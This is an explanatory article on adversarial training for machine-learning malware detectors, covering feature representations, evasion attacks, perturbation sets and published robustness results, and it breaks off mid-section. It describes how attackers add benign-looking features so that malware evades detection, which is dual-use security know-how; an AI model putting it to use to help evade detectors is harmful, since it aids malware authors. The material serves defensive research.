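# Adversarial training for machine-learning malware detectors in feature space

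## Malware detectors, adversarial examples and adversarial training

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning classifier harder to fool. During training, an algorithm alters some of the inputs to raise the classifier's error as much as possible, and the classifier learns to label the altered inputs correctly. Researchers developed the method on images between about 2014 and 2017 and soon applied it to malware detectors, the software that decides whether a program is malicious. Much of this work takes place in feature space, where the algorithm alters the lists of numbers that represent programs to the detector, rather than the programs themselves. This is faster than rewriting programs, which must still run afterward. Real attackers have to rewrite programs, so the method's value depends on how well a detector trained on altered numbers withstands rewritten malware.

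Antivirus products long relied mainly on signatures, which are patterns that an analyst extracts from known malware. In *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification*, Raff and Nicholas (2020) point out that signatures take a lot of work to write and match only the malware they came from. They also cite a study of 100 million computers in which 94% of applications each appeared on only one machine. Detectors therefore have to judge files that nobody has seen before, which is why machine learning is attractive.

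### From program to feature vector

*Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a machine-learning detector as two functions. The first, feature extraction φ, turns a file z into a vector x = φ(z). The second, a classifier, turns x into a score between 0 and 1, and the detector flags the file if the score reaches a chosen threshold. Static features come from reading the file, and dynamic features come from running it, usually inside a virtual machine. The three representations below are all static.

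The simplest representation of a program is a checklist. Windows programs open files, start processes and reach the network by calling operating system functions, known as API calls. Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, collected 34,995 malicious and 19,696 benign Windows files and found 22,761 different API calls in them. They represented each file as a vector of 22,761 zeros and ones, with a 1 for each call the file contained. The vector doesn't include the order of the calls or the number of times each occurs.

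*EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018), a public dataset for Windows malware, uses richer numerical features. They cover each file's size, header fields, imported and exported functions, sections, text strings and the frequency of each of the 256 possible byte values. A file can contain any number of names, so Anderson and Roth use the hashing trick, in which a fixed formula assigns each name to one of a set number of bins (1,024 for imported functions) and the vector records the bins. Two names can land in the same bin, so the vector does not always show which function a file imports. Version 2 added features for the file's data directories, a table of pointers to its parts, bringing the total to 2,381 according to *Machine Learning for Detecting Malware in PE Files* (2022). These features have very different scales, so that study rescales them before training.

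The original EMBER covers 1.1 million files. According to *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (2021), the 2018 edition has 600,000 labelled training files and 200,000 test files, half of them malicious. Anderson and Roth called their first edition relatively "easy" because they counted a file as malicious only when more than 40 antivirus vendors did, which removes the doubtful cases. They published features rather than files because copyright protects benign software. In *SOREL-20M*, Harang and Rudd (2020) complained that this made it hard to produce adversarial examples that are actual programs. Their dataset holds version 2 EMBER features for nearly 20 million Windows files, and 9.9 million malware files that they disarmed by zeroing two header fields.

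For the newer *EMBER2024* collection, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) gathered 3.2 million files from September 2023 to December 2024 and enlarged the feature vector to 2,568 numbers. *A Unified Evaluation of Learning-Based Similarity Techniques for Malware Detection* (2026) still uses an enriched version of the older 2018 edition.

The usual reference for Android is DREBIN, the name of both a dataset and a feature set, and a paper may use one without the other. Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014), in *Drebin*, took four groups of features from an app's manifest, the file that declares its components and requested permissions, and four from its code, such as suspicious API calls and network addresses. Each distinct string is a feature that is either present or absent, which gave about 545,000 features for 123,453 apps and 5,560 malware samples. Any one app has only a tiny fraction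 of these features, so its vector is sparse, meaning almost entirely zeros.

In all three cases, the classifier's only input is the vector. Daoudi, Allix and colleagues (2021) describe such features as an imprecise representation of an incomplete view of the app. Some vectors do not correspond to any working program.

### Evasion, and why a small change is enough

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters malware so that a trained detector labels it benign, whereas a poisoning attack tampers with the training data. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals and can compute which features lower the malware score. A black-box attacker can only submit files and see the verdicts. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses this division in its taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning*. Black-box attackers can still build adversarial examples against a substitute model. These often transfer,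 meaning that they fool the target too, if the two models have learned similar decision boundaries.

An attacker can evade DREBIN's own classifier by changing very few features. The classifier is linear, so an app's score is the sum of the weights of the features it contains. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a malicious app scores 1.2 and the threshold is 0. If the attacker leaves the malicious code in place and adds five features with a weight of −0.3 each, the score falls to −0.3 and the detector labels the app benign. Five features are fewer than one in 100,000 of those available.

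Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the general form of this argument. If an attacker moves each input of a linear model by ε in the harmful direction, the score shifts by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of their weights. The shift grows with the number of inputs, even though the change to each input stays the same. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness.

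This linear explanation is contested for neural networks. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) presents it alongside two others. One is that adversarial examples lie in rare pockets of the input space, and the other is that models rely on features that predict the label well but stop doing so when the input changes slightly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its adversarial version usually do not lie in the same linear region of the network, and that the network is less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. This is evidence against the linear explanation for deep networks, but it does not affect the DREBIN example, where the model is linear by construction and the arithmetic is exact.

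### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for the model parameters with the lowest average loss, the loss being a number that is high when the model's answer is wrong. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

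Here x is an input, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and L the loss. S is the perturbation set, which contains the alterations δ that the attacker may make. The goal is to choose parameters that minimize the average loss when the attacker picks the permitted alteration of each input that gives the highest loss. The bracketed part is the inner maximization, and the search for θ is the outer minimization.

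For images, S usually allows every pixel to change by up to a small budget ε. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, approximates the inner maximization in one step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient gives, for each pixel, the direction in which the loss rises, and the method moves every pixel by ε in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

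$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The symbol Π stands for projection: whenever a step leaves the permitted region, the method moves the image back to the nearest permitted point. ("Descent" is a matter of sign, since descending on the negative loss means climbing on the loss.)

Mądry and colleagues present low loss on every permitted alteration as a guarantee that no permitted attack succeeds. In practice, the guarantee depends on the search, because PGD finds a local maximum of the loss and a worse alteration may exist elsewhere. As empirical evidence that this seldom matters, they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. Pixel values can change in small steps, however, so the result does not necessarily hold for vectors of zeros and ones.

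With malware, one training step runs as follows in the procedure of Al-Dujaili and colleagues:

1. Draw a small batch of feature vectors, 16 in their case, some malicious and some benign.
2. Hold the model fixed. For each malicious vector, search the perturbation set for the version with the highest loss, the one to which the current model gives the least credit for being malware. They allowed the search 50 steps.
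3. Put the altered vectors in place of the malicious originals and keep the label "malicious". Leave the benign vectors as they are.
4. Compute the loss on this new batch and adjust the model's parameters once to reduce it.

The model is slightly different for the next batch, so the search starts again. This takes a lot of computation, because each malicious vector requires up to 50 gradient computations before a single model update.

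Adversarial retraining does not update the adversarial examples as the detector changes. A developer attacks a finished detector once, adds the resulting examples to the training data and trains again. The new detector has a new decision boundary, but the stored examples show where the old one was weak. Goodfellow and colleagues had already stressed that their method keeps updating the adversarial examples to match the current model. Al-Dujaili and colleagues wrote in 2018 that earlier malware studies had only retrained. Papers use the terms "adversarial training" and "adversarial retraining" inconsistently, so it is safer to check which procedure a paper describes than to rely on the term it uses.

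Training on random alterations takes less computation than adversarial training, but it gave little or no protection when Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits. Their ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. Adversarial training reduced this to 17.9%, while training with random noise of the same size left it at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. Random changes mostly cancel out in the network's score, so the protection comes from searching for changes that cause errors.

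### Measuring a detector

A detector tested on 900 benign and 100 malicious programs might flag 9 of the benign ones and 90 of the malicious ones. Its false positive rate, the share of benign programs that it flags, is 1%. Its recall, the share of malware that it catches, is 90%. Its precision, the share of flagged programs that are malware, is 90 out of 99, or about 91%. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is about 0.90. Accuracy is 98.1%, which overstates how well the detector works because most of the programs are benign. On the DREBIN data, a detector that labels every app benign would be more than 95% accurate but have a recall of zero.

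Now suppose an attacker alters all 100 malicious programs and the detector still flags 60. Its robust accuracy is 60% and the evasion rate is 40%. But the detector had already missed ten of those programs before the attack. If it still misses those ten and a tester counts only the 90 it originally caught, the evasion rate is 30 out of 90, or 33%. Careful researchers also report the miss rate for unaltered malware, as Al-Dujaili and colleagues do (8.1% for their ordinary detector).

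Even a 1% false positive rate can produce many false alarms. In *Deep Neural Network Based Malware Detection Using Two Dimensional Binary Program Features*, Saxe and Berlin (2015) observed that a computer in their customers' networks ran about five previously unseen programs a day. A company with 1,000 such computers would get about fifty false alarms a day at a 1% rate, and about five at 0.1%. Each one may block software that somebody needs, and Raff and Nicholas note that users who have to overrule a product too often stop using it. They cite tests in which commercial antivirus products raised fewer than 20 false alarms on over a million files, a rate below 0.002%.

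Joyce and colleagues say that many detection tasks need false positive rates below 0.1%, but research detectors have had much higher rates. Arp and colleagues caught 94% of Android malware at a rate of 1%, or one false alarm per 100 installed apps. Joyce and colleagues caught 94.48% at the same rate in 2025. The detector that Al-Dujaili and colleagues trained without adversarial examples had a rate of 8.2%. At Saxe and Berlin's figure of five programs per computer per day, that would mean about 400 false alarms a day across 1,000 computers.

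Developers usually choose a target false-positive rate first, such as 0.1%, and adjust the detector's threshold to meet it, as *Getting Passive Aggressive About False Positives* (2020) describes. Robustness comparisons also need a fixed false-positive rate. A detector that flags everything has a robust accuracy of 100%, so a hardened model that withstands more attacks may simply flag more of all software, including benign files. Measuring low rates also requires large test sets. Harang and Rudd recommend three to four million files. Al-Dujaili and colleagues used 3,800 benign test files, so a rate of 0.1% would correspond to about four false positives.

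### What changes when the input is not an image

Pixel values can change by small amounts, but a binary malware feature, such as whether an API call is present, can only switch between 0 and 1, so a gradient step of 0.02 towards "present" doesn't correspond to any possible change. The usual budget for images, ε, limits how far any single feature may move. On binary features, it either forbids all changes or allows all of them. Malware researchers therefore often count how many features change instead.

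Any small change to an image leaves a valid image, but changing arbitrary bytes of a program can break it. Some changes that look safe can also break a program. Li and colleagues give the example of an Android app that fails at run time if its manifest no longer lists a permission it uses. The altered malware must still run and do harm. Many studies try to ensure this by letting the attack used in training add features but never remove them.

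Mądry and colleagues chose their perturbation set to capture visual similarity, so that a person would still give the altered picture its original label. The distance between two programs' feature vectors is a less reliable guide to whether the programs behave alike. They can behave differently when their vectors differ in one number, or do the same thing when the vectors differ in hundreds. Checking a program also takes much longer than recognising a picture. Raff and Nicholas cite an estimate of around ten hours for an expert to characterise one malicious file, so no one can check the millions of altered vectors that a training run produces.

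An attacker might want an image classifier to mistake any class for any other, but attackers usually want a malware detector only to mistake malware for benign software, since a benign program's developer gains nothing from having it flagged. Al-Dujaili and colleagues give this as their reason for altering only the malicious vectors. Podschwadt and Takabi (2019), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification*, mention an attacker who floods a detector with false positives until its users stop trusting it, though they consider this attack less straightforward.

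The same paper tested early on how well defences survive the move from images to malware. Podschwadt and Takabi ran twelve attacks against neural-network detectors with four defences:

- distillation, which trains a second network on the output probabilities of the first;
- random feature nullification, which switches off a random selection of features during training and use;
- an ensemble of three differently shaped networks;
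- adversarial training, with a version of multi-step FGSM that rounds its result back to zeros and ones.

The table gives evasion rates in per cent for unaltered malware and for four of the attacks.

| Attack | No defence | Distillation | Nullification | Ensemble | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered malware) | 11.7 | 12.0 | 85.6 | 8.7 | 2.7 |
| Rounded multi-step FGSM | 100 | 100 | 13.7 | 100 | 7.8 |
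| Adding the most benign-looking features | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 27.5 |
| Removing the most malicious-looking features | 100 | 100 | 96.1 | 100 | 100 |
| MalGAN (a neural network generates the additions) | 77.1 | 95.8 | 100 | 12.5 | 62.5 |

Distillation gave almost no protection, and against one attack outside the table it raised the evasion rate from 11.7% to 100%. Nullification stopped some attacks but let most *unaltered* malware through. The ensemble worked well only against MalGAN. Only adversarial training gave substantial protection against most of the attacks, and Podschwadt and Takabi concluded that the other defences, in the form borrowed from work on images, did not work well on malware.

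Adversarial training failed completely against the two attacks that only remove features. Podschwadt and Takabi had left removal out of their threat model, arguing that an attacker needs a great deal of work to rebuild the same malicious behaviour without a given feature, and the rounded FGSM used in training only adds features. They warned that adversarial training works best against the attacks it has trained on. The figures also come from a small dataset of 398 Android apps described by 330 permissions. A quarter of the apps were used for testing, and about fifty of those were malicious, so each malicious app changes a rate by about two percentage points. On a version of DREBIN cut down to 500 features, the attacks were much weaker even without a defence, and the best of them evaded the detector only 32.8% of the time. The ranking of the defences therefore comes from one small dataset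 on which detectors were unusually easy to evade. The attacks changed only feature vectors, and no altered app was built or run.

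## Which changes to a feature vector the training attack may make

A hardened detector learns to resist the changes made by its training attack, the search that carries out the inner maximization. Podschwadt and Takabi's detector trained on added features and failed completely against an attack that removed features. For images, the perturbation set is a ball containing every change δ of size up to ε. For malware, the set needs to resemble what attackers can do to a program. The detector remains vulnerable to any changes attackers can make that the set omits, and it may lose accuracy on ordinary files if the set includes changes that nobody can make.

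### Adding features but never removing them

For binary features, the usual replacement for the ball is the add-only set. A feature that the malware lacks may go from 0 to 1, but a feature that it has must stay at 1. In the notation of Al-Dujaili and colleagues:

$$S(x) = \{\bar{x} \in \{0,1\}^m \mid x \wedge \bar{x} = x\}$$

Here m is the number of features, x̄ is the altered vector, and ∧ means "and", applied to one feature at a time. The condition holds when every 1 in x is also a 1 in x̄. For the vector [1,0,0], the first feature must stay 1 and the other two can be 0 or 1, so the set has four members: [1,0,0], [1,1,0], [1,0,1] and [1,1,1]. These include the original vector, so the training attack may leave the malware unchanged. The set for [0,1,1] has only two members, [0,1,1] and [1,1,1].

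Each unset feature doubles the size of the add-only set, so the set has $2^{m - x^T\mathbf{1}}$ members, where $x^T\mathbf{1}$ counts the ones in x. A file with 100 of the 22,761 API calls used by Al-Dujaili and colleagues has 2^22,661 permitted versions, a number with more than 6,800 digits. No training run can try them all, so the training attack has to search. The add-only rule also doesn't limit how many features may change, so every set contains the vector of all ones, which would represent a program with every API call in the dataset.

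In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) still allow the attacker only to add features. They explain that researchers usually make this assumption to avoid removing components the malicious behaviour depends on. They use it to build a detector whose score cannot fall when features are added. They acknowledge that attackers can also remove or obfuscate features, but exclude both from their threat model.

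The add-only rule is too strict for some changes that attackers can make. Li and colleagues note that an attacker can rename classes in an Android app or sections in a Windows program. DREBIN uses the names of an app's components as features, so renaming a component switches one feature off and another on, and the add-only rule forbids switching a feature off. According to Herzog and colleagues, attackers on Windows also pack programs, which compresses or encrypts the code, and attackers on PDF detectors delete content. The rule can also be too strict for numerical features. EMBER's byte-entropy histogram is normalized, so it holds shares of the file instead of counts. Adding bytes to a file raises some shares and necessarily lowers others, even though the attacker has removed nothing.

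The rule is also too loose, because some additions are impossible or useless. According to Li and colleagues, an attacker who adds an API call to an Android app must not cause a request for permissions that the app doesn't have. Adding permissions that the app never uses is useless, since a defender can remove them before extracting features. *Rethinking the Security of Machine Learning in Malware Detection* (Bostani, 2025) makes this objection to several attacks that add entries to the manifest. Training a detector on such vectors wastes effort on malware that will never reach it.

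### Budgets, bounds and frozen features

A budget usually limits the number of changed features, which on binary vectors equals the ℓ1 norm of δ, the sum of its absolute values. A budget of one feature removes [1,1,1] from the set for [1,0,0] and keeps the other three vectors. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) justifies a small budget because DREBIN has more than a million features, of which an attacker can reasonably change only a few while keeping the malware working. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes a competition in which detectors faced attacks that changed 25, 50 or 100 of 1,461,078 DREBIN features. Even the largest of these budgets is below 0.01% of the features.

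Bostani set the training budget, the number of features the training attack may change, from the average number that PiAttack had to add to evade each detector. PiAttack transplants code from benign apps into malware, and it had to add an average of 30 features to evade a DREBIN-based neural network and 6 to evade a detector that uses only API calls. A budget chosen this way reflects one attack, and an attacker who tolerates more changes can exceed it. The number of features is also a rough measure of effort, because one piece of transplanted code can add several features. PiAttack needed about five pieces per app. Adding six features with one piece may take less work than adding two that need separate pieces.

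Numerical features also need limits on their individual values. Li and colleagues write these as a lower and an upper bound on each entry of δ. For binary features the bounds are −x and 1 − x, so a feature at 1 may change by −1 to 0 and a feature at 0 by 0 to 1. This keeps the result between 0 and 1 but still allows removal. Raising the lower bound to 0 gives the add-only rule. For a count, such as the number of imported functions, a lower bound of 0 on the change lets the number grow but not shrink, and the upper bound caps its growth.

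If both bounds are 0, the feature is frozen. *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an Android permission that the malicious function needs, such as access to the phone's location. It compares its treatment of such features to the "conserved features" in *Improving robustness of ML classifiers against realizable evasion attacks using conserved features* (Tong, Li and colleagues), which Bostani describes as work on PDF malware. Because the training attack never removes a frozen feature, the detector can keep relying on it. If an attacker later finds a way to do without that feature, adversarial training will not have prepared the detector for its absence.

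### Weighting the change with a matrix

Bounds treat each feature separately, although features of real programs rise and fall together. Erdemir and colleagues kept the ball used for images but changed its shape. Their perturbation set is

$$\tilde{\Delta}_{\varepsilon,p} = \{\delta : \|\Omega\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon\}$$

The matrix Ω multiplies the change δ before the norm is taken. The experiments use p = 2, so the norm is ordinary Euclidean length. If Ω is the identity matrix, the set of allowed changes is the uniform ball. If Ω has entries only on its diagonal, the ball becomes an ellipsoid, and feature i can move by at most ε/Ω_ii, so a feature with a larger weight can move less. If Ω also has off-diagonal entries, how much a change to one feature counts toward the limit ε depends on how the other features change. Only the projection step of PGD is different. When ‖Ωδ‖ exceeds ε, the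 algorithm shrinks the whole change until it is within the limit.

An invented example shows the difference. It has two features, file size and the number of imported functions, both measured in standard deviations, and ε is 1.5. One version of Ω weights size by 0.5 and imports by 2, so size can change by up to 3 and imports by up to 0.75. Another version assumes the features have a correlation of 0.8 and uses the Mahalanobis distance, explained below. The table gives the measured size of three changes.

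| Change (file size, imports) | Uniform | Weights 0.5 and 2 | Mahalanobis, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2.00, forbidden | 1.00, permitted | 3.33, forbidden |
| (1, 1) | 1.41, permitted | 2.06, forbidden | 1.05, permitted |
| (1, −1) | 1.41, permitted | 2.06, forbidden | 3.16, forbidden |

The last two changes are equally long, so the uniform ball contains either both or neither. Under the Mahalanobis distance, the third change is three times as long as the second, because files that grow while importing fewer functions are rare when the correlation is 0.8.

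Erdemir and colleagues use a drawing of two classes of points to argue that the shape of the region of allowed changes affects accuracy as well as realism. With a radius of 0.5 around each point, the detector learns a clean boundary but is still open to attacks that make larger vertical changes. With a radius of 0.8, the regions around opposite classes overlap horizontally, so no boundary can classify both correctly. A region that extends 0.5 horizontally and 0.8 vertically avoids both problems.

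They tried several ways of choosing Ω. One was to limit the Mahalanobis distance of a change δ, $\sqrt{\delta^T\Sigma^{-1}\delta}$, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the data, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. They computed Σ from all the training data or from the benign files alone. The benign version steers altered malware towards the patterns of benign software, as an attacker would. They also proved that if the data are Gaussian, a tighter limit on this distance keeps altered vectors more probable under the data's distribution. EMBER's byte counts and hashed names are unlikely to be Gaussian.

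Two other choices put weights on the diagonal, based on either each feature's correlation with the label or its Shapley value, which measures the feature's contribution to the model's score. The weight is inversely proportional to importance, so the most important features are allowed to change the most. The intuition is that an attacker will target the features that most affect the score. But a feature may predict malware well because malware needs it to work, in which case these weights allow the largest changes to a feature that attackers can hardly alter.

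The last choice is an expert's mask, which freezes every feature except those that the expert expects attackers to change.

### What weighting achieved on Windows and PDF malware

Erdemir and colleagues trained a four-layer neural network on EMBER with each version of Ω. The training attack altered 90% of the malicious vectors and no benign ones. Because the same ε allows changes of different sizes under different matrices, they made the comparison fair by choosing ε separately for each method so that the average length of δ was about the same. They repeated this at six lengths from 0.1 to 25.

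The test used 9,000 altered Windows malware files, made with the most successful attacks from a 2019 evasion competition. These attacks all add bytes without changing the program's core function. For 3,000 files, a greedy attack picked the bytes that lowered the score of a known model. The other 6,000 received padding made of a constant value or of text from a benign file. The table shows the percentage of altered files that the detectors still caught, averaged over the six attack sets.

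| Average length of δ | Uniform | Label correlation | Shapley | Mahalanobis (benign files) | Expert's mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82.7 | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 85.3 |
| 1 | 83.3 | 85.7 | 85.5 | 85.9 | 86.7 |
| 6.7 | 86.3 | 88.2 | 88.3 | 89.0 | 92.0 |
| 11 | 89.3 | 90.0 | 90.3 | 90.9 | 92.9 |
| 18 | 90.2 | 90.5 | 90.5 | 90.7 | 94.8 |
| 25 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 89.5 | 89.0 | 95.8 |

The ordinary network caught 73%. Erdemir and colleagues report that every weighted version beat the uniform one at the same length, but the margins varied widely. Without the mask, the best weighting gained at most 2.7 percentage points, and at length 18 it gained half a point, which is no more than the variation between training runs. The best uniform detector reached 90.2% and the best detector with weights computed from data reached 90.9%, so a developer, who is free to choose the length, could get most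 of the benefit of these weights by training the uniform version at a greater length.

The mask did much better, and its advantage mostly grew with the budget. It also used information that the other methods lacked. Erdemir and colleagues observed that the test attacks affected only three groups of features (the byte histogram, the byte-entropy histogram and the section information) and let the training attack change only those. They call this best-case expert knowledge. A real defender would have to know in advance which features the attacks change, and the mask would not cover an attack that altered the imported functions. Li and colleagues similarly concluded in their survey that effective defences often require the defender to know which manipulations the attacker can use.

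The averages combine very different results for different attacks. When the greedy attack had targeted an ordinary neural network, 832 of 1,000 files evaded the ordinary detector. The uniform version missed 233 at length 25, and the masked version missed 25. One kind of padding evaded the ordinary detector only 35 times in 1,000, but every uniform and masked version did slightly worse, with up to 52 evasions.

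Accuracy on unaltered files fell from 96.6% to between 94.9% and 96.3%. Erdemir and colleagues give no false positive rates for EMBER, so they may not have compared the detectors at equal rates. They also made the altered files once, without targeting each hardened detector. Their results on altered files therefore measure resistance to transferred attacks, and an attacker who targeted a detector directly would probably do better.

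The PDF experiment used a stronger attack. EvadeML can add, remove and swap objects in a PDF, so a set of changes limited to additions would not have covered it. The data had 110,841 samples with 135 features each. Both hardened models did best at an average length of 1.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered files | Altered malware caught |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.52% | 11.1% |
| Uniform | 97.64% | 87.4% |
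| Mahalanobis (benign files) | 97.83% | 92.9% |

Here weighting cut the evasion rate from 12.6% to 7.1% without using any knowledge of the attack. Most of the improvement still came from adversarial training itself, which also raised the error rate on unaltered files from about 0.5% to more than 2% with either set.

Erdemir and colleagues also certified some of their models, but only for a detector of Twitter spammers with 31 numerical features, so their malware detectors have no such guarantee. A certificate proves that no change within a given set can alter the model's answer for a given input, which failed attacks cannot prove, however many there are. One method replaces the network with a simpler bound that a linear program can solve. Using it, they certified 34.7% of 1,000 spammers against uniform changes for the uniformly trained model and 43.0% for the Mahalanobis-trained one. Against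 Mahalanobis changes, the figures were 80.2% and 81.3%. These higher figures are little evidence of greater robustness, because the two kinds of certificate cover different sets of changes. Comparing the two models on the same set is more informative. The Mahalanobis-trained model's certified share was about 8 points higher against uniform changes and about 1 point higher against Mahalanobis changes.

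A second method, randomized smoothing, classifies many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and takes the most common answer. With noise shaped by the benign covariance matrix, it certified 90.1% of samples for the Mahalanobis-trained model and 66.5% for the uniform one.

### Constraints learned from data

Weights penalize implausible changes but do not rule them out, and some combinations of features never occur. In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) give the example that a network traffic record of a UDP connection cannot contain flags from TCP, a different protocol. They learned such rules by starting with every possible rule and eliminating each one that a real observation breaks. Suppose the data have two binary features and contain only [0,0] and [1,1]. The first observation eliminates the rule "at least one feature is present",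 and the second eliminates "at least one is absent". Together, the two remaining rules require the features to be equal.

Sheatsley and colleagues found that up to 82% of the adversarial examples that standard attacks produced on network intrusion and phishing data broke the rules their method had learned. They did not test the method on malware, and it would be hard to apply to malware because the number of candidate rules grows exponentially with the number of features.

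Bostani, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Level Up with ML Vulnerability Identification*, looked for a simpler kind of rule in Android apps, namely which features occur together. An app that sends text messages, for example, uses a particular API call and also needs the permission to send them. Bostani's thesis, which reprints the study, describes two kinds of dependency:

- If two features have a correlation of exactly 1 in the training data, neither ever occurs without the other. A training attack that adds one must add both.
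- An algorithm sorts all the features into groups by following chains of correlated features. Each feature joins the group that it can reach through the chain whose weakest link is strongest. A training attack that adds a feature must add at least one other from its group.

The extra features count towards the budget, so the training attack can make fewer free choices than before.

Bostani measured what share of the features added by two attacks satisfied the learned rules. The average was 73.8% for PiAttack, which inserts code from real apps, and 44.6% for PGD limited only by a budget. The rules therefore separate realistic changes from arbitrary ones, but they also reject about a quarter of the features that came from real code. When Bostani used the rules to detect suspicious apps, this flagged 75.4% to 97.5% of the adversarial examples from three attacks, but also 4.3% to 6.9% of the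 unaltered apps.

Bostani then compared adversarial training with three perturbation sets: one limited only by a budget, one with Erdemir and colleagues' non-uniform perturbations, and one with the learned rules. For each detector, all three had the same budget. The table shows the percentage robust accuracy against PiAttack, averaged over five training runs.

| Detector's feature set | Features | Budget | Budget only | Non-uniform | Learned rules |
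|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 10,000 | 30 | 83.4 | 88.0 | 92.7 |
| DroidAPIMiner (API calls) | 337 | 6 | 25.4 | 43.3 | 59.9 |
| RAMDA (selected permissions, API calls and intents) | 269 | 15 | 53.5 | 62.4 | 73.5 |
| R-PackDroid (counts of system API components) | 2,155 | 15 | 20.4 | 25.4 | 28.5 |

The order is the same in every row, and the differences are larger than most of those on EMBER. False positive rates were nearly identical across the three sets, at 0.4% for DREBIN and about 1% for the others, so the learned rules' better results did not come from flagging more benign apps. The comparison is more reliable than the absolute figures, which are flattering because PiAttack was used both to set the budget and to test the detectors, and the test included only malware that the detector had caught before the attack. The DREBIN detector with learned rules missed 19% of unaltered malware.

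A separate experiment suggests that the choice of companion features matters, and that adding more features at random would not be enough. Bostani retrained DREBIN's linear classifier on adversarial examples built with different companion features. Companions chosen by the grouping algorithm gave a robust accuracy of 82.9%. Taking the most correlated features gave at most 69.4%, and taking the least correlated gave at most 24.0%.

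Rules learned from data also depend on which apps the data contain. On apps released between 2020 and 2022, newer than the training set, the DREBIN detector with learned rules had the highest robust accuracy of the four versions, at 80.2%, but the lowest accuracy on unaltered apps, at 85.2% against 89.1% for the ordinary detector. Bostani suggests that purely data-driven methods may worsen a detector's loss of accuracy on newer apps, because features that always occurred together in older apps may not do so in newer ones. Bostani proposes continual retraining or rules from human experts.

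## How the training attack searches for the worst permitted vector

With only three features, the training attack can check every permitted version of a program. Suppose, with invented weights, that a detector gives each program the malware probability σ(1.0 + 0.8a − 1.5b − 1.0c). Here a, b and c are features with the value 0 or 1, and σ is the logistic function, $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, which turns any number into a probability. Feature a is typical of malware, while b and c are typical of benign software. The loss for a malicious program is the negative logarithm of this probability, so it rises as the detector becomes less sure that the program is malware. Under the add-only rule, the malware [1,0,0] has four permitted versions:

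| Version | Number passed to σ | Malware probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1,0,0] | 1.8 | 0.86 | 0.15 |
| [1,0,1] | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| [1,1,0] | 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| [1,1,1] | −0.7 | 0.33 | 1.10 |

The last version has the highest loss, so the detector trains on it with the label "malicious". Training on [1,1,1] moves the weights of b and c up towards zero, so adding these benign-looking features hides malware less well. Training on the original vector would not change either weight, because both features are 0 in it.

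Each of the 22,761 features that is absent from a file doubles the number of permitted versions, so the attack cannot list them all. For a file that contains 100 API calls, testing each possible addition separately would take 22,661 runs of the detector just to choose the first feature to add. One gradient computation estimates the effect of every feature at once, so the methods below all use gradients.

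That estimate holds only for very small changes. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (Grosse, Papernot and colleagues, 2016) explains that an attack on images can take small steps and recompute the gradient before it changes much. A binary feature has to jump from 0 to 1, and the gradient may be quite different after the jump. The search can instead treat features as continuous and round them at the end. But the loss before rounding may be a poor predictor of the loss afterwards, as *The Robust Malware Detection Challenge and Greedy Random Accelerated Multi-Bit Search* (Verwer, Nadeem and colleagues, 2020) points out. In the toy detector, the vector [1, 0.4, 0.4] has a loss of 0.37, but rounding turns it back into [1, 0, 0], which has a loss of 0.15.

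### Four searches for binary vectors

Al-Dujaili and colleagues proposed four approximations in 2018. Two move through the continuous space and round at the end, and two jump directly from one binary vector to another.

The rounding searches take 50 steps. At each step they move every feature up or down by 0.02, following the sign of the gradient, and keep it between 0 and 1. After the last step they round the result, restore any features of the original malware that were switched off, and keep the new vector only if its loss is higher than the original's. The number of steps has to suit their size. Fifty steps of 0.02 are just enough to take a feature from 0 to 1, but 20 would take it only to 0.4, and rounding at 0.5 would undo every change.

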